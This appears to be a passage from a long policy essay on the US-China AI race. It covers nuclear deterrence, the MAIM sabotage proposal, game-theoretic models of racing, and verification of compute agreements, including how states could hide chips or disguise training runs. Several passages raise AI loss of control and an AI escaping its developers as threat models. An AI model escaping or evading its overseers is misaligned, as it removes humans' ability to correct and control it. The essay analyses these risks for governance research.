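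Governments have reasons to be more careful than companies. They don't lose customers when a model is three months late, and they have to answer to the people an accident would harm. They can also slow down all their own companies at once, but a government afraid of losing to China may choose not to. Trump reportedly put off the 90-day draft of his executive order on early access to new models for this reason, which is more direct evidence of national rivalry weakening a safety measure than anything in the companies' records.

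Governments took similar risks in the Cold War. Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order, although he knew this made an accidental nuclear war more likely. But the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks in the 1960s, while the rivalry was still intense. So rivalry doesn't always stop countries from taking precautions either, particularly when those precautions barely reduce their military strength.

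The race with China therefore probably does most of its harm indirectly. American companies have enough reasons to hurry without it, but the race adds an argument against laws that would make them all slow down together. That argument is persuasive partly because some of those companies repeat it.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

The critics usually assume that slower is safer. Kreps disagrees because she is more worried about war than about laboratory accidents. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she argues for getting through the uncertain period before AGI quickly. Her argument rests on what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. When a country arms to protect itself, its rivals can't tell whether it is planning to attack, so they assume the worst and arm as well. AI makes this worse because nobody can count algorithms the way they count missiles.

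She also expects AGI to help governments predict each other's reactions. If the United States and China ran similar simulations, they might at least agree about what would happen if one of them took a certain step. She thinks countries and companies could do this without a central authority, by keeping their own systems and agreeing only on common methods for testing them. She warns that a slow, secretive race would instead fill the world with systems that are almost AGI and fail in ways nobody understands.

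Her main historical evidence is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the confusion continued long after both superpowers had nuclear weapons, which they did from 1949, 13 years before the Cuban Missile Crisis. That fits Brundage's point that the superpowers needed years to work out deterrence, and fast AI progress might not allow that much time.

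Kreps would also have governments watch each other's progress, which could make developers either more or less careful. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give two teams with an enmity of 0.5, and skill that varies as much as caution can, a 56 per cent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if it also knows its rival's. But if enmity is 1 and skill varies twice as much, knowing the rival's capability raises the chance from 33 to 42 per cent. A team that discovers a hated rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. So a visible race is safest between countries that don't hate each other much, which are also the countries most likely to agree to be watched.

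Most of what Kreps hopes for comes from openness rather than speed. Governments could share test results and track each other's compute without developing AI any faster. Brundage would have them use the extra time to test models and agree on rules before his four kinds of crisis become likely. Going faster shortens the period of uncertainty that worries Kreps, but it leaves less time to find out whether the simulations meant to prevent a war can be trusted. She admits that an AI's mistakes could build on one another and cause an escalation nobody wanted.

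## What the winner would gain, and how the loser might respond

A country might reasonably accept a higher risk of accidents if winning the race would let it dominate everyone else. But racing is harder to defend if winning would bring less power than Aschenbrenner believes, or if the losing country would go to war to stop anyone from winning.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages the winner might gain. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.) A country with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple its rivals using cyberattacks or new kinds of drone, but their nuclear weapons would still work. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those weapons too, leaving its rivals defenceless. Only the monopoly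 amounts to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

### How a lead could turn into dominance

Either version could begin with an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Like Aschenbrenner, they think the resulting superintelligence could speed up weapons research and undermine nuclear deterrence.

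In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, who answered Aschenbrenner in 2024, accept this possibility for the sake of argument. They conclude that it would require a sudden military leap. If the leap were gradual, other countries could keep up with AI of their own or intervene before the leader finished. The leap would also have to overcome nuclear weapons.

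In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough to overpower a rival. If AI improved in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In late 2026 the American lead in models was only several months. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into one of many levels, but progress that fast would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

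### Why nuclear weapons would still matter

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed country would remain very dangerous to invade even if its enemy had superintelligence. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before the nuclear age, such a country would have been almost helpless without a powerful ally.

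Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, where size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Greater wealth doesn't change this, so an AI boom would not by itself allow the United States or China to conquer the other.

To escape this situation, the winner would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, or intercept practically all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival keeps 200 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or only about 13 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each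 weapon.

The weapons might not fail independently, because a cyberattack on the rival's command system could disable many of them at once. Fearon would respond by cutting these systems off from outside networks much more rigorously. He adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

The rival could also use decoys, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country as traffickers smuggle drugs. It could keep missile submarines in a lake, out of reach of foreign navies. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

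Fearon concludes that the possibility of China reaching AGI first does not justify panic, intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties is weaker too, because a country that cheated would still face its rival's nuclear weapons.

### What nuclear weapons would not protect

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and some, such as Japan and Germany, rely on an American promise to defend them. Fearon accepts that AGI might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to shut down an enemy's communications could greatly strengthen ordinary military operations. North Korea is hardly an encouraging example, since it is poor and isolated as well as hard to invade. A winner might dominate the world economy and most governments without disarming the loser, and some governments would consider that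 well worth racing for.

The countermeasures could also take too long. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. An enemy with AI might find weaknesses faster than shipyards could fix them. The same paper suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but this would risk a destabilising arms race.

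Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do if AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He also writes that he has no "considered views" on AI systems that threaten security as agents in their own right. That is a serious gap, because nuclear deterrence depends on a government's fear of losing its cities, and an AI that had escaped its developers would have none.

Fearon also doubts that it is useful to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good reason to take superintelligence seriously, but it is not evidence that a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Fearon gives Americans a reason to be less afraid of losing to China, but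 not of losing control of AI, which is one of the critics' main objections to racing.

### The temptation to strike first

Leaders might believe that a rival was about to disarm them even if Fearon is right that it couldn't. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A government that expects its rival to become unbeatable may launch what Mueller calls a preventive attack on data centres, chip factories or researchers while it still can.

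Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered such an attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did not carry out either attack.

Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why a government might hold back from attacking a rival over AI as well. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become especially likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side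 fears that the other will fire first.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any country with a national superintelligence project: its rivals can keep up if they can steal the work, and may attack if they can't. Rivals might hold off if they hadn't realised how important the project was, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the country would have little reason to hurry. They might also hold off if they thought they could still win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety. The project would be difficult to hide because it would use so much electricity and equipment.

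Mueller is more hopeful. He thinks nuclear powers will usually be able to deter large, open attacks, because everyone can see how much damage a war would do. Sabotage is harder to deter, since the victim may not know who did it. China might also prefer to let the Americans get to AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use.

He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. Companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to exaggerate it, and the essays in favour of dominance make the problem worse. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's "eternal 1991" as a reason for Beijing and Moscow to fear an American project. Aschenbrenner wanted to convince Americans that winning would decide everything, and a Chinese official who believed him would conclude that losing would be just as decisive for China.

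### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose MAIM, a plan to keep the peace by threatening to sabotage AI projects that might give one superpower a monopoly. They think roughly this kind of deterrence already exists, because data centres are so hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and still wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

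A government would start by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly tamper with the training to make the resulting AI worse, and later openly attack the cooling or power systems. Missiles would be close to a last resort. To keep a dispute from becoming a war, Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

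"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI because China could see it by satellite and wouldn't wait for the United States to win the race or lose control of its AI. The paper also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. Its alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), doesn't require trust, only that each government believe the other is able and willing to sabotage its project.

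In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage can't stop algorithms and chips from improving, so MAIM would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. If companies became good at keeping out hackers and spies, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left, and a wrong guess about what a data centre was training could lead to nuclear war. Mueller argues that a losing country might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen, so the threat of like-for-like retaliation would not deter it.

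MAIM also depends on inspections to keep governments from attacking harmless data centres. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, suggests that the fear of sabotage could persuade countries to accept them. That would bring MAIM closer to the critics' proposals, although the countries would be agreeing under threat.

### A footrace with a bullet at the end

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may be right to run if the opponent has all ten miles to go. But if both runners start level and can agree to cancel the race, Goldstein and Salib think the runners obviously should.

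Whether it is obvious depends on how much the runners value their lives. Let L be the value of a runner's life in millions of dollars and p the chance of winning. Cancelling the race changes nothing, so its value is zero. Running is worth 50p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero if:

p > L ÷ (L + 50)

| Value of the runner's life | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 17% |
| $50 million | 50% |
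| $200 million | 80% |
| $1 billion | 95% |

A runner who values life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use when they assess safety rules, should run if the chances are even. Goldstein and Salib's conclusion requires the runner to value life above the prize or to dislike risk, as most people would. The regulators' figure comes from how people treat very small risks, and hardly anyone would accept an even chance of death for a few tens of millions. A runner who values life at $200 million would lose an average of $75 million by running an even race.

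Loss of control would be like a road that might collapse and kill both runners. Suppose the chance of collapse is 20 per cent and a life is worth $200 million. Even a runner certain to beat the opponent would only break even, because an 80 per cent chance of gaining $50 million balances a 20 per cent chance of losing $200 million.

Goldstein and Salib recognise that in AI, unlike in a footrace, a longer lead may bring a bigger prize. This gives a country that is far ahead a reason to keep racing. When two countries are nearly tied, extra effort gains little because the rival can match it. In late 2026 the United States was somewhere in between. Its models were only months ahead of China's, but it had far more compute.

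### If the other runner keeps going

One runner can't cancel the race, because if you stop and your opponent doesn't, you lose and are shot. So if your opponent is certain to continue, you should run however much you value your life, since even a small chance of winning is better than none. Goldstein and Salib avoid this problem by assuming that both runners can agree to stop. For the United States and China, they suggest a joint laboratory that would build the world's best AI under shared control, but each country would still worry that the other was racing in secret.

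In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the finance scholar David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race that is already under way. If a country waits, its rival deploys AGI and either dominates that country or destroys everyone. If the country deploys first, it risks the same disaster but might win. The disaster would be equally bad for the country whoever caused it, so it cancels out when the country compares waiting with deploying. Tan therefore thinks that making the possible disaster worse would not deter either country, and that even a serious accident would not stop the race.

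This conclusion holds only if the danger is just as great when one country stops. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 per cent if both countries race and 20 per cent if only one does. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of gaining 50 by winning or losing 50 by coming second. These balance out, so only the 30 per cent risk of disaster counts. A country that stops alone faces a 20 per cent risk of disaster and an 80 per cent chance of losing 50, which is an average loss of 40. Stopping alone is better if the extra ten points of risk from racing do more than 40 in expected harm, so the disaster must be a loss of more than 400, or eight times the loss from coming second.

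Fearon thinks losing would be less terrible than most people in this debate assume. If losing did only 10 units of harm, the disaster would have to do more than 220 for the country to be better off stopping alone. The country would still have a reason to race, but a much weaker one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find something similar with a fuller model. They assume racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing. If a government thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough, it is better off pausing even while its rival races. The temptation to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level. Goldstein and Salib think that is the best time to stop, but they let the runners cancel the race together, whereas in this model each country chooses for itself. When the race is close, an agreement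 is therefore more valuable, but without one each country is also more tempted to race.

One of Tan's remedies is to make the winner share the prize, so that coming second is bearable. Aschenbrenner and Amodei propose sharing the benefits of AI with countries that accept their terms. Such an offer would reduce the pressure to race only if China believed it before the race was over.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

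Katzke and Futerman use the hawks' own premises to argue against a race. If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would be catastrophic, and rivals would have good reason to attack the project that was building it. Whoever controlled it could also overthrow democracy at home. They think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and nothing if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

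They also give a case in which a country would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it considers both outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build it. So their argument doesn't show that racing is always irrational, and much depends on whether an agreement could reduce that 20 per cent.

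*Against racing to AGI* makes a weaker numerical case for restraint than it suggests. After adjusting for the dangers of racing and doubts about decisive advantage, it gives a country a payoff of 3 if both countries hold back, 3 if only that country races, 1 if both race, and 0 if only that country holds back. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these payoffs a country that races still does at least as well as one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. The paper warns readers not to rely on the exact values. Its stronger argument is that racing makes the rival more likely to race, when China doesn't seem to be racing yet. It takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

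Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to Aschenbrenner's plan. They object to his assumptions that China won't start a preventive war before the United States wins and that Washington will then care enough about safety to set up a proper regime. He would offer China a deal to avoid war only once the United States was clearly going to win, which is when China would have the most reason to attack. Dung co-authored this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the model by Roussel and colleagues, so the three are not independent judgements.

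Among the former OpenAI staff who oppose racing, Kokotajlo has the view closest to Katzke and Futerman's, because he also accepts that superintelligence could bring overwhelming power and fears losing control of it. Brundage's argument does not depend on one side gaining a decisive advantage, though he too fears a preventive attack.

Adler doubts that building AGI first would settle much. Fearon believes careful precautions could protect the nuclear command systems in Adler's example. If he is right, the United States has less need to contain China than Adler supposes. None of the three relies on Fearon's view that nuclear weapons would protect the loser, although it is one of the strongest arguments against needing to win the race.

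## Whether an agreement could be verified

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would fail because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. Brundage's standards, Adler's verifiable yielding, Kokotajlo's Plan A and the pause that Amodei now supports all depend on someone detecting the cheating. No rival states have yet tried to verify an AI agreement, so the only evidence comes from proposed designs, small experiments and calculations.

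*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that the computing a country declares does what the country says it does, and that the country has no large undeclared computing projects.

A country might break an agreement by lying about what its declared data centres are doing, or by openly doing work that breaks the rules, such as releasing a model without the required tests. It might also run secret work in a declared data centre, or build a secret data centre.

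A country that cheats will choose the method least likely to be discovered. Suppose inspectors have a 99 per cent chance of catching secret work in a declared data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. The country would then use a hidden data centre, so the chance of catching it would be about 30 per cent, and better equipment in the declared data centres would not raise that chance.

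### Checking declared data centres

Most proposals rely on compute accounting. A known set of chips can do only so many operations a day, so if the declared work accounts for all of them, no capacity is left for secret training. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI can't do without it. Electricity is harder to verify because it has too many other uses, and algorithms are harder because they take up almost no space.

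Inspectors would still need to know that the declared work was real. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the data going in and out of groups of chips. The owner commits to a record of this traffic, so nobody can change it later. Inspectors then pick pieces of work at random and rerun them on separate computers with no outside connection. If the results don't match, the record is false.

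Inspectors need to repeat only a small random sample of the recorded work. If 1 per cent of the recorded pieces are false and inspectors repeat 500 pieces chosen at random, the chance that all 500 are genuine is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. But matching results show only that the data centre ran the program it declared. Inspectors must also check that the program isn't disguised training, and nobody has a proven general way to do that.

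Electricity use provides a separate check. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so their demand for power rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tested whether a meter outside the chips could detect training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users. The method detected most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but training an equally good model took 93 per cent more compute, so a cheat would get only about half as much training out of the same chips.

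That result applies to training in which the chips work in step. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) added detailed measurements of the current that a single Nvidia H200 chip draws. They cover training, answering users and work unrelated to AI, including some training hidden inside work declared as answering users. These data help researchers build better detectors, but a large data centre has many thousands of chips, and its owner may be trying to evade detection.

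Another method, attestation, uses security features inside the chip. Secure boot stops the chip from running unapproved system software. The chip can then sign records of its work with a secret key stored inside it. Another feature, Confidential Computing, can let an inspector test a secret model without getting a copy of it or revealing the test to the model's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software.

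Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions. China would also have to trust chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated attestation of a model's answers as "near-term" and estimated that within two or three years companies could comply with a rule requiring it. The hardware is already in commercial use, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't document an attestation service for their customers.

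*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says human inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and putting up cameras to make sure none leave. But cameras can't show what a chip is calculating. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty against superintelligence therefore provides for inspectors to stay on site continuously, or for chips to remain switched off, until remote monitoring is secure. Governments willing to allow more access could make up for immature technology.

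### Who is building the tools

Former OpenAI staff helped start this field. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces it to a 2020 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks, published a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. Brundage, then at OpenAI, was the lead author. In 2025 he co-wrote Baker's report and the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. His later work on auditing at AVERI aims to persuade companies to accept weaker versions of the same checks.

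Some of the people who most want an agreement have been fairly frank about the problems with verifying it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate verification methods, but say that cheats could probably get round the ones that use chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that international proposals depended on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as chips that measure their own use.

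Several teams began testing equipment in 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put monitoring equipment on H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team is trying to defeat that equipment and will publish the results, including any failures. Those results should be better evidence than the designers' opinions.

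Inspectors might want to wipe a rack's memory regularly so that a secret training run could not build up progress from one day to the next. When Amodo first tested this, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. At that speed, a data centre that wiped its racks every day would have no time for other work.

Astral Codex Ten reported in July that the technology Plan A needs was one or two years away, which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Brundage's guess of late 2027 for treaty-grade audits falls within that range.

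### Finding data centres that nobody declared

New chips are relatively easy to follow because so few factories make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

The American government already does a little of this. When it moved to sell some chips to China in January 2026, it required chipmakers to check who their customers were and have an outside laboratory confirm how powerful the chips were, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

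Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need a rival's cooperation from those that don't, such as satellite pictures. A satellite can find a large site by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100 chips use about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which would look odd with a row of cooling towers. One program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

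A site with 1,000 H100 chips needs only the sort of chiller a hospital might have on its roof, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. A government could disguise a bigger site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

Satellites can't see inside buildings, so inspectors would also need information from insiders. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, and they also recommend staff interviews and ordinary spying. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

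Suppose 300 people work on a hidden project and each has a 1 per cent chance of informing on it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 26 per cent. A government that chose its staff for loyalty and threatened their families might well keep the risk that low. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

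Anyone breaking the agreement could also spread the work over many small sites, but this makes training much harder. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run of this kind had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's total, which nobody could organise in secret.

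### What 30,000 hidden chips could do

Imagine that a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 97 per cent of them. The missing 3 per cent is 30,000 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 4×10^14 useful ones during training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the hidden chips could do:

30,000 × 4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 9×10^25 operations

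Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of late 2025 took about 5×10^26 operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest runs of late 2026 would take about 2×10^27. In 90 days, the hidden chips could complete about a fifth of one of the largest runs of late 2025, or a twentieth of one from late 2026.

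| Hidden chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to do 5×10^26 | Time to do 2×10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 9×10^25 | 16 months | 5 years |
| 300,000 | 9×10^26 | 7 weeks | 6 months |
| 660,000 | 2×10^27 | 3 weeks | 3 months |

The second row is about 1.5 per cent of the world's AI chips, treating them all as H100s. The third is Epoch AI's middle estimate of the amount of compute that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. A government that controlled a small percentage of the world's chips could therefore train a leading model fairly quickly.

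Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would cap the computing used for training, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The 30,000 chips would exceed the lowest limit by a factor of more than 90 but stay well below the highest. The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to do 10^24 operations.

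Counting operations overstates the danger in one way, because developers spend a lot of compute on experiments before they know what to train. But it understates the danger from a country that already had a powerful model when the agreement began, because that country could secretly run copies of the model on the hidden chips without training anything from scratch.

### Testing Plan A's figures

The AI Futures Project claims that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips by looking for huge data centres and following the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

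Outsiders have found far less. Epoch AI's list of the biggest AI data centres covers only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity. These figures don't refute the claim, because both come from public sources and Epoch AI was looking only for the biggest sites.

Sales records reveal more, and Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips, or 78 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. To get down to 1.5 per cent, governments would have to find another 700,000. Governments have powers that researchers lack, but those 700,000 would probably include the chips that smugglers had worked hardest to hide.

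The figure could be much worse for China than for the world. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute, and Kokotajlo doubts that even the Chinese government knows where they all are. It might find most of them by promising not to punish anyone who declared them. So 99 per cent is a reasonable target for two governments that both want the agreement to work, but nobody has shown that they could reach it. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the Plan A team also disagreed about secret projects and still has "substantial uncertainty".

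The AI Futures Project also expects verification to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of a data centre. This is about right for the equipment. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the cables leading out of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of its price. Taps on the much faster connections inside it would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

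The checks would also slow AI work. Inspectors can repeat a piece of work exactly only if the same input always produces the same output, and companies don't usually run their chips that way. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that making outputs repeatable slows its work by about 5 per cent, while DeepSeek calls the slowdown minimal. Thorough verification might therefore slow work by several per cent rather than one. That is still a small slowdown, and it would affect every country in the agreement, so it wouldn't put any of them behind the others.

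### Whether AI can have an equivalent of nuclear inspectors

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the main drawback of inspections is that they can expose a country's secrets. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they argue that arms control works when inspectors can tell a weapon from a civilian product without learning much else. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect a nuclear power station and learn very little about the country's military forces.

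Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is different in both respects. A system that plans deliveries can also plan attacks, so inspectors can't tell what it is for by looking at it. To find out more, they would have to see its algorithms, its training data and how people use it, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

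This is a very good argument against a treaty that tries to ban military AI. Harack and colleagues, who are much more optimistic about verification, also expect detailed rules for AI in weapons to face severe political difficulties. But Brundage, Adler and Kokotajlo mostly want limits on how capable AI becomes, or tests that every powerful model must pass. An inspector can measure how much training a data centre does without knowing whether the model will plan deliveries or attacks.

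Secrecy is still a problem for these agreements, because armed forces would have to open their own large data centres too. Engineers hope to build equipment that shows inspectors whether a data centre passed and reveals almost nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, describes a gateway device that would record all of a cluster's traffic for later checks. The design is schematic and doesn't address undeclared chips. Vaynman and Volpe are right about current tools, though their conclusion may not hold for the tools available in 2028.

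They would prefer an "AI cartel", in which the leading countries and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. They take encouragement from the Cold War, when the superpowers moved their long-range missiles into underground silos but kept launching satellites from above ground, which made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart. A cartel might help prevent surprise attacks, but it would do little about loss of control, since people could lose control of a civilian model just as easily as a military one.

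In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that inspectors would have anything to inspect. He ranks dangerous technologies by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear weapons are easy to detect because they need big factories and special materials. Biological weapons are harder, but companies that make DNA can watch for dangerous orders. He considers AI the hardest to detect, because anyone can copy a model in seconds, and training one on rented computers looks like weather forecasting.

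Koonin's description fits small models much better than leading ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips from a handful of factories, and satellites can see the buildings. The October experiment also suggests that inspectors with a power meter could tell whether chips were training a model or answering users. But they would need permission to install the meter, and Koonin expects authoritarian governments to cheat while democracies obey. The United States therefore has good reason to reject any agreement that gives its inspectors less access in China than Chinese inspectors get in America.

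He also argues that no government could keep limits on AI for long, because patients, farmers and many others would lose its benefits. This would be a serious objection to a total ban, but even Plan S, the strictest of Kokotajlo's five options, would leave existing models in use.

### How much a cheat could gain

A country could break an agreement openly or secretly, and the fastest way would be to openly use the data centres it had declared. If the country with a million chips expelled the inspectors and used its 970,000 declared chips, it could do the 2×10^27 operations of a leading 2026 training run in about two months. Its 30,000 hidden chips would need five years.

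If one country broke a verified agreement, everyone would know. A rival with similar compute and models could restart its own programme within days, so the cheat would gain only a few days' lead. This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, which depends on a country getting months ahead before anyone responds. But verification wouldn't stop the race from starting again, and the United States has so much more compute that China might fear an American breakout more than the United States would fear a Chinese one. Brundage's penalties and Plan A's threat to destroy data centres are attempts to deal with this.

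A secret project would be slower than the legal ones because it would have less compute. Plan A describes one with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when it forecasts 200 million worldwide, about half of them used for AI research. The legal research projects would together have 200 times as much compute as the secret one. That advantage matters less if an agreement forbids the legal projects to go beyond a certain level, because the secret project could then overtake them while they waited.

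Better algorithms make it easier each year to hide a training run. A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, and it could perform about 3×10^25 operations in 90 days. A leading run in late 2026 takes about 64 times as many. If algorithms improved fourfold a year, which is Amodei's estimate of how fast costs were falling, then after three years a site that size could train an equally good model in 90 days (4^3 = 64). If the agreement slowed improvement to twofold a year, reaching that point would take six years.

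A country might also discover a much better algorithm and tell nobody, and counting chips would not reveal it. Limits on compute would at least slow such discoveries, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent violations indefinitely, and think governments should use the time an agreement gives them to prepare defences.

The time they would have depends on how much computing dangerous AI requires. If it takes 100 times as much as a leading run in 2026, a site too small to find reliably could train it after about six years if efficiency improves fourfold a year, or about 13 years if it doubles each year. If it takes no more computing than a 2026 run, they would have three to six years. Even three years is longer than the one- or two-year lead that Anthropic and Aschenbrenner hope to use to make AI safe.

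## How far the rebuttals persuaded governments, experts and the public

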